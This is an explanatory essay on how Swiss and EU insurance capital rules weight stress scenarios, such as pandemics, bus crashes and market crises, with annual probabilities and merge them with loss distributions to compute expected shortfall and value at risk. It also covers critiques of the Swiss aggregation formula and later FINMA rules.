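# Attaching probabilities to stress scenarios in insurance and bank capital rules, and what this offers for AI risk

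## How capital rules use scenarios and loss distributions

A stress scenario describes one bad event, such as an influenza pandemic, an explosion at a chemical plant or a 30% fall in share prices, and the losses it would cause. Supervisors of banks and insurers have used such scenarios for decades, usually without saying how likely they are. They also rely on statistical models, which give a probability for losses of every size but draw on data from mostly ordinary years. A few capital regimes combine the two. They assign a scenario an annual probability, called its scenario weight, and merge the scenario with the model's output, so that both affect how much capital a firm must hold. The Swiss Solvency Test, the capital test for Swiss insurers, did this with an explicit formula. The approach is appealing for catastrophic AI risk, which has many scenarios but almost no loss records.

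### Why insurers and banks hold capital

An insurer takes premiums now and pays claims later, sometimes decades later. Its capital is the value of its assets minus what it owes. If claims are higher than expected or investments lose value, capital absorbs the loss, and policyholders go unpaid only after the capital runs out. A bank's capital protects its depositors in much the same way when loans go bad.

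Older capital rules used a simple ratio. The European Union, for example, required life insurers to hold capital equal to 4% of their mathematical reserves, the money set aside for future benefits. The Swiss Federal Office of Private Insurance pointed out in its *White Paper of the Swiss Solvency Test* (2004) that an insurer that reserved cautiously therefore had to hold more capital than a less careful rival with similar business. The requirement also did not depend on what the insurer invested in, and the office blamed the ratio for the large shareholdings that European insurers built up. Several insurers then got into difficulty when share prices crashed in 2001 and 2002, bond yields fell and people lived longer.

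The newer regimes instead use probability to estimate how large a loss a particular firm could make over the next year. According to *Swiss Solvency Test (SST)*, a web page of FINMA, which now supervises Swiss insurers, an insurer's capital must exceed the amount the test requires, called target capital. Falling short does not by itself make an insurer insolvent. The supervisor intervenes in stages, starting with measures such as a recovery plan or a cut in dividends.

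### Loss distributions, value at risk and expected shortfall

A loss distribution is a model's estimate of how likely each size of loss is over one year. The one-year period is a convention, since an insurer can sell some of its assets within days but is tied to other assets and many of its policies for decades. The Swiss Federal Office of Private Insurance chose one year in its *Technical document on the Swiss Solvency Test* (2006) because the industry often uses it.

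The easiest way to picture such a distribution is as a simulation. A computer generates 10,000 versions of next year and sorts them from the largest loss to the largest profit. Two figures then summarise the bad end of the list:

- Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that only a set share of the years exceed. For the 99.5% VaR, 50 of the 10,000 years are worse.
- Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss in the worst set share of years. The 99% ES is the average over the worst 100.

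The tail level is the share of worst outcomes used to set the capital figure. The Swiss Federal Council's *Verordnung über die Beaufsichtigung von privaten Versicherungsunternehmen* (the ordinance on the supervision of private insurers) uses expected shortfall (ES) with a tail level of 1% over the following 12 months. The European Union's Solvency II regime uses value at risk (VaR) with a tail level of 0.5%.

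The running example is an imaginary insurer whose annual loss follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 100, say in millions of francs. A profit is therefore as likely as a loss, and in about two years out of three the result lies within 100 of zero.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 99% VaR | 2.326 × 100 | 232.6 |
| 99.5% VaR | 2.576 × 100 | 257.6 |
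| 99% ES | 100 × φ(2.326) ÷ 0.01 | 266.5 |

Here φ(2.326) is the height of the standard bell curve at the point that only 1% of outcomes exceed, about 0.02665. The Swiss measure therefore gives about 267 and the European one about 258. (In the Swiss rules of 2004 and 2006, target capital also included a margin that would pay another insurer to take over the policies if the first one failed. The Swiss Federal Council now places the cost of holding capital in future years in the value of the insurer's liabilities instead. The example leaves it out.)

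The two figures are so close because the losses follow a bell curve, and they move apart once the extreme losses get worse. Suppose the losses in the ten worst of the 10,000 simulated years were each 1,000 larger. The 99.5% VaR would not change, because the same 50 years would still lie beyond it. The 99% ES would rise by 100, from about 267 to about 367, because those ten years are a tenth of the 100 years it averages.

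This is the main reason the Swiss office preferred ES. It expected real insurers to have a few very large losses at very low probabilities, and it wanted a measure that reflected their size. But an average over the worst 1% of outcomes depends heavily on the part of the distribution for which a firm has the least data. A mistake there directly affects the capital figure, whereas VaR would have ignored some of it.

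### Standard models and internal models

Insurers calculate the loss distribution with either a standard model or an internal model. A standard model is the supervisor's own risk model, which any ordinary firm can run with its own figures. An internal model is built for a single firm, which needs the supervisor's approval to use it for the capital calculation. The Swiss Federal Council (2006) requires FINMA to provide standard models that fit the risks of most insurers. If a standard model fits a particular insurer badly, FINMA can require changes to it, the inclusion of scenarios, or a different model. Large reinsurers, which insure other insurers, typically use internal models because their business varies too much for one template. Swiss Re, for instance, calculated its 2026 solvency figures with an internal model approved by FINMA.

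Standard models are deliberately simple. The Swiss model for market risk had 23 risk factors in 2004, including interest rates, exchange rates and a single worldwide share index. It assumed that changes in these factors follow a joint normal distribution and that their effect on the insurer's capital is linear, so a 20% fall in shares reduces capital by exactly twice as much as a 10% fall. For life insurance, the office had too little data to estimate how far mortality or disability rates might move, or how they move together, so it set those numbers in discussion with experienced actuaries. Even the part of the calculation that looks purely statistical therefore included a good deal of expert judgment before any scenarios were added.

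### Scenarios with no probability

Capital rules use scenarios in three ways. The simplest is the supervisory stress test, in which the supervisor describes an event, the firm or the supervisor calculates the loss, and both check whether the firm would survive it. FINMA reports in *Measures for promoting stability* that it ran mortgage and interest-rate stress tests on selected banks and took action where the results were unsatisfactory. During 2024 and 2025 it also worked with the Swiss National Bank on a climate analysis of possible losses at UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, under several scenarios reaching to 2050.

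A supervisor can use a stress scenario without giving it a probability. The loss under the scenario and a view of how much the bank can bear are enough to start a conversation about its mortgage book, which is often all the supervisor wants. Insurers use scenarios too. By 2004, Canadian insurers had to model their business plans for the next three to five years under several of them.

A scenario alone does not determine how much capital a firm should hold. If a scenario would cost the example insurer 500, the insurer should surely hold 500 if the event comes once in twenty years, but hardly anyone would insist on it if the event comes once in a million years. A list of twelve scenarios raises a further problem, because nothing in the list determines whether to add the losses up, take the largest or take an average. A supervisor can avoid these questions by ordering every firm to hold enough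 to survive a particular scenario. But in choosing how severe to make that scenario, the supervisor implicitly chooses how unlikely a loss firms must be able to survive.

### Shocks sized to a probability

Solvency II works in the opposite order, starting from a probability and then looking for the event that matches it. The EU's Solvency II Directive, adopted in 2009, ties an insurer's capital requirement to the 99.5% VaR over one year, a loss that the insurer should exceed no more than once in 200 years. Its standard formula, the counterpart of the Swiss standard models, breaks this down into shocks for separate risks. The property shock, for example, assumes that buildings instantly lose 25% of their value.

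The insurer recalculates its balance sheet after each shock, and the drop in its capital is the charge for that risk. A correlation formula combines the charges. Two charges of 100 and 200 with a correlation of 0.25 come to

√(100² + 200² + 2 × 0.25 × 100 × 200) ≈ 245,

which is less than their sum of 300, since both shocks will seldom strike in the same year.

A 25% fall in property prices is a point on a loss distribution, although it reads like a stress scenario and a firm's board can discuss it as one. For the example insurer, the matching shock would be a loss of 258, which anyone who knows the distribution already knows. Any error in the distribution therefore carries over to the shock. If the data behind the distribution contain no pandemic, for example, a 1-in-200 shock to death rates will be too small. The method also cannot easily include a specific event that someone thinks will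 happen once in 50 years, or once in 1,000, because every shock must be set at the same probability level.

### Scenarios with a weight

The Swiss test keeps the event as its author described it and assigns it a probability. For example, in 2006 the office put the annual probability of its pandemic scenario at 1%. It then took, roughly, a probability-weighted average of the model's distribution for an ordinary year and the distributions that would apply if each scenario happened. The test calculates ES from this combined distribution, so a more likely or more costly scenario can directly raise the capital requirement.

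Swiss law still provides for this method. The Swiss Federal Council requires insurers to include in target capital the scenarios that their models capture poorly. It lists this kind of aggregation as one option, alongside changing the model or adding a surcharge. FINMA undertakes to tell an insurer if it must use this method, six months ahead where possible. The 1% for a pandemic dates from 2006 and should not be taken as a current weight.

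In 2004 the office explained why it used scenarios when a distribution already gives a capital figure. Its main reason was that it did not trust its own models for extreme losses. The assumption that market movements follow a bell curve often fails when markets are depressed, which is when it matters. In the running example, a loss of 500 is five standard deviations from the mean, so under the normal distribution it comes about once in 3.5 million years. If a pandemic would in fact cost this insurer 500, and pandemics come about once a century, the model understates the chance of that loss by a factor of about 35,000, and a run of ordinary years would not reveal the error.

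Another weakness was that the standard model for health insurers treated insurance losses as independent of financial losses, although a pandemic can cause both at once. The 2006 pandemic scenario combined 42,000 deaths in Switzerland with lower interest rates and a halving of transport and tourism share prices, and each insurer had to work out the joint effect on its own business. Scenario designers can specify such connections directly, whereas a model's connections have to be estimated from data that may contain no year in which they appeared.

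The office considered building better models of the extremes instead, but decided that they would become too complicated for a standard that every insurer has to run. It also liked scenarios because managers understand them and because they give the company and the supervisor something concrete to discuss. The compromise was a simple model with a handful of weighted scenarios added to it. The drawback was that every scenario that counted towards capital now needed a probability, which the office left to either the supervisor or the insurer's appointed actuary to supply.

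## The Swiss formula for adding weighted scenarios to a loss distribution

Once a scenario has a loss and a weight, an insurer has to merge it with the loss distribution from its model. The Swiss Federal Office of Private Insurance published a formula for this in its 2006 technical document. Strictly speaking, the formula applied only to the standard model, but Haier and Pfeiffer (2012), in *Scenarios and their Aggregation in the Regulatory Risk Measurement Environment*, called it a sort of industry standard that some insurers with internal models also used. Both worked at FINMA but gave their personal views.

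### Building the combined distribution

The office began with a simplification: at most one scenario happens in a year, and it happens only once. Each scenario has a weight, p₁ for scenario 1, p₂ for scenario 2 and so on up to scenario m. A year without any scenario, which the office called a normal year, gets the probability that remains:

p₀ = 1 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ)

With one scenario at 1% and another at 0.5%, the normal year has a weight of 98.5%.

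Next, the insurer works out what each scenario would cost. The loss c₁ is the capital it would expect to have at the end of a year without scenario 1, minus the capital it would expect to have with it. This includes indirect effects. One of the office's examples is a dirty bomb in a European city, which would lead to insurance claims but also harm financial markets and the wider economy.

Losses are negative numbers in the 2006 document, which tracks changes in capital, but positive in the running example. The formula has the same form under both conventions.

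The next step is the boldest. The formula assumes that a scenario makes every possible outcome of the year worse by the same amount. Let F₀(x) be the probability that the loss in a normal year is at most x. In a year with scenario 1, that probability becomes

F₁(x) = F₀(x − c₁)

The office illustrated this with an industrial explosion that costs an insurer 100 million francs. A year that would have made a profit of 30 million instead loses 70 million, and a year that would have lost 50 million loses 150 million. The curve keeps its shape and shifts 100 million to the right.

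Finally, the formula takes the average of all these curves, using the weights:

F(x) = p₀F₀(x) + p₁F₀(x − c₁) + … + pₘF₀(x − cₘ)

Statisticians call this a mixture. The insurer then calculates expected shortfall (ES) from F just as it would have done from F₀.

The office also explained the result with two baskets. One contains all possible results of a normal year, and the other contains the scenarios and many blank tickets for "no scenario". If you draw one item from each basket, add the two losses, and repeat this many times, the totals follow the distribution F.

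The total loss is L + S, where L is the ordinary loss and S is the extra loss from the scenario basket. S is 0 with probability p₀, c₁ with probability p₁, and so on. The total is at most x if, for example, S equals c₁ and L is at most x − c₁. Because L and S are independent, the probability of that combination is p₁ × F₀(x − c₁). Adding these products for the normal year and all the scenarios gives the formula.

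Shifting the curve without changing its shape therefore makes the same assumption as drawing S independently of L, namely that the scenario does not affect the insurer's other results that year.

### A scenario with a loss of 300

Without any scenario, the example insurer has a 99% ES of 267, and in its model, a loss of 300 or more occurs about once in 740 years. We then add a scenario that would cost the insurer 300 and has a weight of 1%.

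Out of 10,000 simulated years, about 100 contain the scenario. Their losses centre on 300 but vary widely, because the insurer's ordinary gains and losses continue. About 63 of these scenario years are among the worst 100 years overall, with an average loss of 360. In the other 37 scenario years, the insurer does well enough elsewhere to stay out of that group. The rest of the worst 100 are 37 bad years without the scenario, with an average loss of 298. The ES is therefore 0.63 × 360 + 0.37 × 298, or about 337.

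When the model's losses follow a bell curve, there is an exact expression for this, which the office built into its spreadsheet for life and health insurers. The insurer first finds q, the loss that only 1% of years exceed under the combined distribution. For one scenario with weight p and loss c, and a standard deviation of σ, it then calculates

ES = [(1 − p) × σφ(q/σ) + p × (σφ(z) + c × (1 − Φ(z)))] ÷ 0.01, with z = (q − c)/σ

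Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the share of outcomes below a given point. In the example, q is 267.3. The normal year contributes 1.109 to the sum in square brackets and the scenario contributes 2.262. Dividing the total, 3.371, by 0.01 gives 337.1.

The insurer has to merge the distributions before it calculates ES. If it calculated ES for each kind of year and then took the weighted average, it would get 99% of 267 plus 1% of 567, or about 270. The scenario would barely affect the result, because averaging would spread its cost over all 10,000 years instead of concentrating it in the worst 100.

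| Scenario weight | Roughly once in | 99% ES | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 267 | – |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 275 | 8 |
| 0.5% | 200 years | 305 | 38 |
| 1% | 100 years | 337 | 71 |
| 2% | 50 years | 383 | 116 |

The increase in ES is nearly proportional to the weight up to a weight of 1%. Above that, ES grows more slowly because scenario years already fill most of the worst 100, so additional ones increasingly displace other scenario years. If one expert considers the event a 1-in-200-year risk and another a 1-in-50-year risk, their weights differ by a factor of four, but the resulting capital differs by only about a quarter. This is partly because the scenario's loss of 300 is not much larger than the 267 that the insurer would have to hold anyway.

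### A scenario with a loss of 1,000

The next table uses a much larger loss, which shows the effect of the weight more clearly. It also gives the 99.5% value at risk (VaR), the measure used in Solvency II.

| Scenario weight | 99% ES | 99.5% VaR |
|---|---|---|
| none | 267 | 258 |
| 0.01% | 274 | 258 |
| 0.1% | 343 | 265 |
| 0.6% | 718 | 903 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3% | 1,109 | 1,097 |
| 30% | 1,223 | 1,213 |

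At a weight of 0.1%, the scenario occurs in ten of the 10,000 years. All ten are among the worst 100, with losses of about 1,000 each, and the other 90 are ordinary years with an average loss of 270. The ES is (10 × 1,000 + 90 × 270) ÷ 100 = 343. Each further scenario year replaces the mildest of the worst 100, which has a loss of around 250. Every additional 0.1% of weight therefore adds about 75 to the ES, until scenario years make up all of the worst 100 at a weight of 1%.

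From there on, the weight matters much less. At 3% there are 300 scenario years, and the ES is the average of the worst third of them, made up of 1,000 from the scenario and 109 from ordinary losses. At 30% it is the average of the worst thirtieth. Even if the scenario were certain to happen, the ES would only reach 1,267, the scenario's loss plus the original ES. So if one expert puts the probability at 3% and another at 30%, their capital figures differ by only about 10%, whereas going from 0.1% to 1% almost triples the figure.

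Whether a weight as low as 0.01% has a small effect depends on the size of the loss. When the weight is well below the 1% tail level, a very large loss raises the ES by roughly its weight times its size, divided by 0.01. A loss of 100,000 with a weight of 0.01% would therefore raise the ES from 267 to about 1,264. Most of the capital figure then depends on whether someone judges that the event comes once in 10,000 years or once in 100,000.

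By contrast, the scenario has little effect on the VaR while it occupies fewer than 50 of the 10,000 years, because 50 years are worse than the 99.5% VaR. At a weight of 0.4%, the 40 scenario years and the ten worst ordinary years lie beyond the VaR, which is 309. At 0.6%, there are 60 scenario years, so the VaR falls among them and jumps to 903. Over the same range, the ES rises from 570 to 718.

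Probably no one can tell a 1-in-250-year pandemic from a 1-in-167-year pandemic. Under VaR, moving from the first estimate to the second would triple the capital requirement, while most other disagreements about the weight would make almost no difference.

Mathieu Cambou and Damir Filipović, mathematicians at the Swiss university EPFL, made a similar point about VaR in a conference talk, *Scenario Aggregation for Solvency Regulation* (2013). They showed that VaR can be less robust than ES, despite its reputation for being the more robust measure. Their example is a loss that is either 0 or 1, where the probability of a 1 is exactly the tail level. The slightest change in that probability can move the VaR from 0 to 1, while the ES barely changes. Insurers' losses rarely take only two values, but adding a large scenario to a bell curve produces something close to this, with many ordinary years,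 a few terrible ones and almost nothing in between.

### Two scenarios in the same year

The formula assumes that at most one scenario can happen in a year. This is plainly false, and the office knew it. *Swiss Solvency Test in Non-life Insurance* (Luder 2005), an article from inside the office, said that the possibility of two scenarios in a year was ignored for simplicity. The 2006 document added that this was acceptable because the scenarios were rare and few.

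That is a reasonable defence for unrelated scenarios. Suppose the example insurer faces two scenarios, each with a loss of 300 and a weight of 1%. If the two cannot happen in the same year, 200 of the 10,000 years contain one of them, and the ES is 383. If they are independent, 198 years contain only one and one year contains both. The ES is then 385, and the difference is too small to worry a supervisor.

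The defence fails when one event makes the other more likely. Suppose that each scenario coincides with the other in half of the years in which it occurs, so that 100 years contain only one of them and 50 contain both. Each scenario still has a probability of 1%, and the average scenario loss over all years is unchanged, but the ES rises to about 490. The formula would still give 383, because it uses only the individual weights.

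Designers can write the link into the scenario, as in the Swiss pandemic scenario, which includes a fall in share prices. But they have to think of the connection in advance and give the combination its own weight.

Haier and Pfeiffer showed that adding scenarios one after another can give a different distribution from adding them all at once. With the Swiss formula, adding them one at a time amounts to treating them as independent, so two insurers using different procedures would report 385 and 383. The gap is small here, but a supervisor who wants comparable figures has to specify which procedure to use.

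### The rest of the year

Sliding the curve is more questionable, because it implies that in a year with a pandemic or a terrorist attack, everything else varies exactly as much as in a normal year.

Luder acknowledged that this would not always hold, since large insurance losses might affect capital markets, but he reported the argument that the effect would have faded considerably within a year. That is plausible for a hailstorm but harder to believe for a pandemic, after which share prices, interest rates and claims could all be less predictable than usual for many months. The insurer can include the average fall in share prices in the scenario's loss, but the formula does not account for the additional uncertainty.

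For the example insurer, the Swiss formula produces an ES of 337 when the scenario has a loss of 300 and a weight of 1%. The ES would be 304 if the loss in a scenario year were always exactly 300, and 376 if the insurer's other results varied twice as much as usual in such a year. Nearly half of the scenario's effect on capital therefore comes from the ordinary variation in other results that the formula adds to the scenario's loss.

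The formula can also misstate losses when they do not grow in proportion to the shock. Suppose a firm loses 10 for every 1% fall in share prices but owns options that cover any fall beyond 20%. It loses 200 in a 30% crash. The formula then adds ordinary market swings to that loss, so another 10% fall appears to cost a further 100, even though the options would cover it. For a firm that has sold such options, the formula could instead understate losses, because it would miss that they grow faster as prices fall.

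Haier and Pfeiffer worked out when this problem disappears. One could shift the underlying quantities, such as share prices and interest rates, and then revalue the insurer, instead of shifting its losses directly. The two methods give the same distribution if the effect of two changes together always equals the sum of their separate effects. The standard model for market risk assumes this, so the formula is consistent with that model. But the condition generally fails for real insurers, and a firm may have built an internal model for that very reason.

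A scenario can raise the capital requirement even when none of its possible outcomes is bad enough to matter. Cambou and Filipović construct such a case in their 2013 working paper *Scenario Aggregation*. Their imaginary insurer loses money when interest rates rise and when natural catastrophes strike, but reinsurance limits its catastrophe loss to 5. The scenario is a sharp fall in interest rates, which earns the insurer 1. The model assumes that catastrophe losses tend to be higher when rates fall, so the average result in such a year is still a loss of 1.32.

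The total loss in that scenario cannot exceed 4, the maximum catastrophe loss minus the gain on interest rates. The insurer's 99% VaR is about 4.1, so no year with this scenario can be among the worst 1%. The Swiss formula raises the requirement anyway, because the scenario's average loss is positive and the formula shifts the entire distribution by it, including outcomes that the scenario rules out. Cambou and Filipović argued that making such years more likely should, if anything, reduce the capital requirement, because it leaves less probability for the very bad ones.

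Finally, the scenario might tend to arrive at a bad moment. Reinsurers, for instance, are most likely to fail after large catastrophes, when insurers need them most. The same working paper gives an upper limit for this:

ES(L + S) ≤ ES(L) + ES(S)

The limit holds however closely the two kinds of loss are connected. For a loss of 300 with a weight of 1%, the ES of the scenario losses alone is 300, so the total ES cannot exceed 567. It would reach 567 if the scenario struck only in the years that were already the insurer's worst 1%. The formula's result of 337 assumes no connection. If a supervisor suspects one, the total could be anywhere in the wide range between 337 and 567.

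### The objections of Cambou and Filipović

Filipović was criticising a system he had helped create. The Swiss Finance Institute's *How Scenario Aggregation Can Improve Risk Management* (2015) says he co-developed the Swiss Solvency Test during his time at the office.

Some of the objections concern the scenarios and their probabilities, both of which the supervisor chooses. Cambou and Filipović warned that either could be unrealistic or unjustified. They also pointed out that if the supervisor changes the scenarios or probabilities from one year to the next, capital requirements can move across the whole industry at once. In the first table, raising a weight from 0.5% to 1% increases the ES by about 11%. Every insurer with similar business would face that increase, even though its business had not changed.

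Letting insurers set the weights would hardly help. The working paper questions whether a firm can determine the probability of a precisely described event. A pandemic with 42,000 deaths and a 50% fall in tourism shares will never happen exactly as described, so its weight must represent a range of similar events. The formula does not define how wide that range is.

Cambou and Filipović objected to the formula itself. They considered the shift too simplistic. They also thought that it acted on the mean of the distribution when it should have focused on the tail, and that nothing controlled how far the combined distribution could move from the original. These last two objections seem overstated. In the example with a loss of 300 and a weight of 1%, the mean rises by only 3 while the ES rises by 71, so most of the effect reaches the tail.

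Scenarios whose weights add up to 2% also cannot change the probability of any outcome by more than two percentage points. But this limit still allows an ES of 267 to become 1,000, and it is unrelated to any stated standard that a model should meet. The working paper's deeper complaint was that the supervisor had never specified what a model had to satisfy to pass.

The formula is quick to apply and needs little data. The Swiss Finance Institute notes that a complex internal model can take days to run. The Swiss method needs only the finished distribution and a single loss figure for each scenario, so an insurer can add a scenario or change a weight in minutes. A more realistic method would require the insurer to estimate its whole range of results in a pandemic year, including how much more uncertain everything else would become, and hardly any insurer has the data for that.

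Cambou and Filipović granted that scenarios chosen by judgment avoid the errors that come with choosing a statistical distribution for the underlying risks. They also thought it reasonable to give all insurers the same scenarios, so that the supervisor treats firms equally and outsiders can see the full definitions.

Their best-known objection is that the formula penalises cautious insurers. It rests on a lower limit for the combined ES:

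ES(L + S) ≥ ES(L) + E(S)

E(S) is the average scenario loss over all years, including those in which no scenario happens. The proof is easy to follow with the simulated years. It starts with the worst 100 of the 10,000 years before any scenarios are added, then distributes the scenario losses at random across all 10,000. Because scenario losses are independent of a year's other losses, these 100 years receive the same scenario loss on average as any others, and their average loss rises from ES(L) to ES(L) + E(S). They may no longer be the worst 100, but if other years have overtaken them, the new worst 100 must have an even higher average loss.

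Capital therefore goes up whenever E(S) is positive, however pessimistic the insurer's model already was. Suppose the example insurer had been very careful and used a standard deviation of 200 instead of 100. Under its model, a loss of 300 or more would then occur about once every 15 years, and its ES would be 533. A scenario with a loss of 300 and a weight of 1% would still raise this to 554. The increase is smaller than the 71 the less careful insurer has to add, but the careful insurer may question having to add any capital at all.

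Haier and Pfeiffer considered the same problem from the supervisor's side. If two companies merge the same scenarios with different models, the one with the harsher model still gets the harsher result, so it might be fairer to give them different scenarios. They rejected the idea because a supervisor with many companies would find it impractical and would struggle to show that it was treating them equally. Cambou and Filipović (2017) later published an alternative that leaves a model unchanged if it already gives a scenario enough probability.

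The strength of the objection depends on what the scenario is for. If the model leaves out pandemics, a pandemic is an additional risk, and it should raise the capital requirement no matter how cautiously the insurer has modelled hailstorms and share prices. The lower limit then only reflects the need to hold capital against an extra risk. The Swiss Federal Office of Private Insurance intended the formula for this case and told insurers to merge only scenarios whose risks the model left out.

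But the office also wanted the scenarios to make up for its models' weakness in the extremes, and FINMA restated that aim in 2012, in guidance that Cambou and Filipović quoted in their talk. Such scenarios overlap with risks that the model already includes, such as share prices, which every insurer's market model covers in some form. A firm that has already allowed for severe crashes has good reason to object when the formula requires more capital for a crash scenario.

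## Which scenarios count towards Swiss capital

If an insurer's model already contains a risk, adding a scenario for the same risk counts that risk twice. Suppose the example insurer's model already includes an event with a loss of 300 and a probability of 1%, so its ES is 337. Merging a scenario for the same event raises the ES to 385, so the insurer holds capital against two such events although it faces only one.

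To prevent this double counting, the Swiss Federal Office of Private Insurance divided its prescribed scenarios of 2006 into two groups. Insurers merged scenarios into the capital calculation if the standard model left out their risks, and only had to calculate the loss for the others. The office still thought these loss calculations were useful, because a concrete event can show people elsewhere in the company how large a risk is, and because insurers can use the result to check the model's assumptions.

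### The bus and the stadium

Two accident scenarios illustrate the distinction the office made. In the first, part of a football stadium collapses and causes a panic among 10,000 spectators, leaving 50 dead, 50 fully disabled and 2,400 with other injuries. In the second, a bus carrying 50 people on a company outing crashes, leaving 15 dead, 25 fully disabled and 10 with other injuries.

Only the bus crash counted towards capital, although the stadium panic is by far the bigger accident. The stadium spectators work for many employers, who buy accident cover from many insurers, so each insurer pays roughly in proportion to its market share. The standard model already allowed for accidents that hit the whole market like this. It did not allow for accidents like the bus crash, where all the passengers work for one company and a single insurer covers them all.

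An insurer with a tenth of the market would pay disability pensions to five people after the stadium panic and to 25 after the bus crash. The office assumed a pension of 64,000 francs a year, starting at an average age of 40, so the bus crash would cost the insurer 1.6 million francs a year, possibly for decades. Only an insurer with more than half of the market would pay more disability pensions after the stadium panic than after the bus crash.

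Insurers also had to calculate their losses from four hailstorms, each with a map of the damage by postal code. The model already contained hailstorms, so the results did not affect capital, as with the stadium.

This works well for accidents, because anyone can check whether a model includes an event that hits one insurer alone. The check is much harder when the model includes a milder version of the scenario. For instance, the non-life model already had a distribution for errors in the money set aside for old claims, but a 10% shortfall in that money still counted as a scenario. Disability rates already varied in the life model, and a 25% jump in new disability cases counted too. The market model covered share prices and interest rates, yet the office added a "financial distress" scenario in which shares, property and hedge funds lose 30%, interest rates rise by three percentage points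 and a quarter of customers cancel their policies.

In each of these cases, the supervisor's distrust of the model and the insurer's complaint about double counting are probably both partly justified, because the model gives such events some probability but perhaps too little. The 2006 division did not allow for this, since a scenario was either included at its full weight or left out.

### The 2006 list

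The office prescribed the following scenarios for the standard model:

| Scenario | Weight | Type of insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza pandemic | 1% | all |
| Explosion at a chemical plant | 0.5% | non-life |
| Bus crash on a works outing | 0.5% | non-life, health |
| Terrorism | 0.5% | all |
| Financial distress | 0.5% | all |
| Money set aside for claims is 10% too low | 0.5% | non-life, health |
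| Rise in disability | 0.5% | life |
| Mortality falls twice as fast as expected | 0.5% | life |
| More and longer sickness benefits | 0.5% | health |
| All policyholders under 45 leave | 0.5% | health |
| Deflation | 0.1% | all |
| Six historical market crises | 0.1% each | all |
| Default of reinsurers | varies by insurer | all |
| Stadium panic | none | non-life, health |
| Hail | none | non-life |

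The weights are annual probabilities of 1%, 0.5% or 0.1%, except for the default of reinsurers, for which each insurer calculated its own probability. A bus crash, an exploding chemical plant and a mass departure of young customers all get 0.5%, though it is hard to believe they are equally likely.

The oddest entries are the six market crises: the crash of 1987, the fall of the Japanese share market from 1989, the European currency crisis of 1992, the rise in American interest rates in 1994, the Russian crisis of 1998 and the share price crash of 2000. All six happened within 14 years, yet each is weighted as a once-in-1,000-years event, which implies that one of the six would recur about every 170 years. These weights would be far too low as estimates of how often markets crash. They make more sense as a small addition to a market model that already produces some crashes, but the division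 into two groups was meant to avoid adding to risks that the model already covers.

Together, the small weights come to 3.7% for a life insurer, 4.2% for a non-life insurer and 4.7% for a health insurer, leaving out the default of reinsurers. A non-life insurer should therefore expect some scenario from the list about once in 24 years. Many of the scenarios would cost a typical insurer fairly little. If all of them were ruinous, the weights would matter much less than the losses, because the totals are several times the 1% tail level.

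An insurer might profit from some scenarios. The office allowed insurers to count such a profit if the scenario was prescribed, but not if they had designed it themselves.

### A borrowed loss for terrorism

The terrorism scenario reused the loss from another scenario instead of describing an attack. Each insurer had to pick the scenario that terrorists were most likely to cause and that its policies covered. The terrorism scenario had a flat weight of 0.5%.

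For a non-life insurer, the explosion at the chemical plant is an obvious choice. In this scenario, the plant has 500 employees and is next to a town of 20,000 people. The escaping gas kills about 30 people and disables about 230, and the plant is shut for four months. An insurer that picked this scenario would count the same loss twice in the formula, at 0.5% for an accident and 0.5% for an attack, which is equivalent to one scenario at 1%. With a loss of 300, this raises the example insurer's ES from 305 to 337.

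Under this rule the office did not have to invent an attack, and the loss at least depended on what the insurer covered. But the probability stayed at 0.5% whichever scenario the insurer chose, although attacks on a chemical plant and on a works bus are surely not equally likely. The choice also gave insurers some freedom over their own capital requirement, since an insurer that considered the bus the more likely target might count a much smaller loss. The rule also did not exclude the stadium panic, although the stadium was arguably the most plausible target on the list. An insurer that chose it would bring back into its capital requirement, at a weight of 0.5%, a loss that the office had deliberately left out.

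### From a fixed list to case-by-case decisions

Later rules replaced the fixed division with a judgment about each insurer's model. Under FINMA's Circular 2017/3, which took effect in January 2017, a scenario had to count towards target capital if the insurer's model did not sufficiently reflect it. FINMA could prescribe scenarios for all insurers or only for particular ones. Insurers also had to write their own scenarios, justify them and review them every year. They had to calculate each loss assuming they would take no countermeasures after the event. Separately from this yearly calculation, FINMA could order stress tests in which insurers reported their planned countermeasures.

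Much therefore depends on the word "sufficiently", which the circular did not define for scenarios. The closest it came was a general limit on simplifications. An insurer's omissions and simplifications together should not change its SST ratio (available capital divided by required capital) by more than 10%.

Applying this limit to a missing scenario requires a weight. If the example insurer added an omitted scenario with a loss of 300, its ratio would fall by about 3% at a weight of 0.1% and by about 12.5% at a weight of 0.5%. Someone who believes the event happens once in 1,000 years could therefore reasonably omit it, but someone who believes it happens once in 200 years could not. So the disputed probability affects whether a scenario counts at all, before the formula is applied.

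The rule is now in Article 43 of the Insurance Supervision Ordinance (Federal Council 2006, since revised). The article defines prescribed scenarios as hypothetical events that insurers must expect within 12 months "with a certain probability" and that would harm some of them to a certain extent. It gives neither a number for this probability nor a method for finding one. Insurers in unusual situations must adapt the prescribed scenarios and explain why. If an insurer's model does not sufficiently reflect a scenario, FINMA chooses between aggregation, a model change and a surcharge (add-on).

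Only aggregation requires an explicit probability for the scenario itself. When an insurer changes its model, the probability is implicit in the model's parameters, and a supervisor can set an add-on as a sum of money without stating a probability. But for the example insurer, an add-on of 38 has the same effect as giving the loss of 300 a weight of 0.5%, and an add-on of 71 has the same effect as a weight of 1%. Whoever chooses between the two amounts is therefore implicitly judging how likely the event is.

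Circular 2024/1, FINMA's *Schweizer Solvenztest (SST)* (2024), replaced the 2017 circular in September 2024. It deals mainly with procedure and leaves the substance of the scenario rules to the ordinance. FINMA publishes the requirements for each year's test, including prescribed scenarios, six months before insurers must submit their reports, so the list of scenarios can change every year. According to PwC (2026), FINMA's guidance for the 2026 reports has applied since January 2026. Neither Article 43 nor the circular requires FINMA to publish a weight with each scenario, so one cannot tell from the rules whether the 2025 and 2026 scenarios came with public weights.

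FINMA's *SST 2024 Survey* (2024), which covers 131 insurers, still includes the pandemic, the works outing, the stadium panic, the industrial accident and terrorism. The economic scenarios have changed more. They now include a worldwide recession, a worldwide depression, stagflation and a fall in Swiss property prices, but no longer the old market crises or deflation. FINMA's *SST 2019 Survey* (2019) had a scenario for Brexit and a eurozone crisis, which the 2024 survey doesn't include. Both surveys show how much of an insurer's capital would be left after each scenario, a measure that involves no probability.

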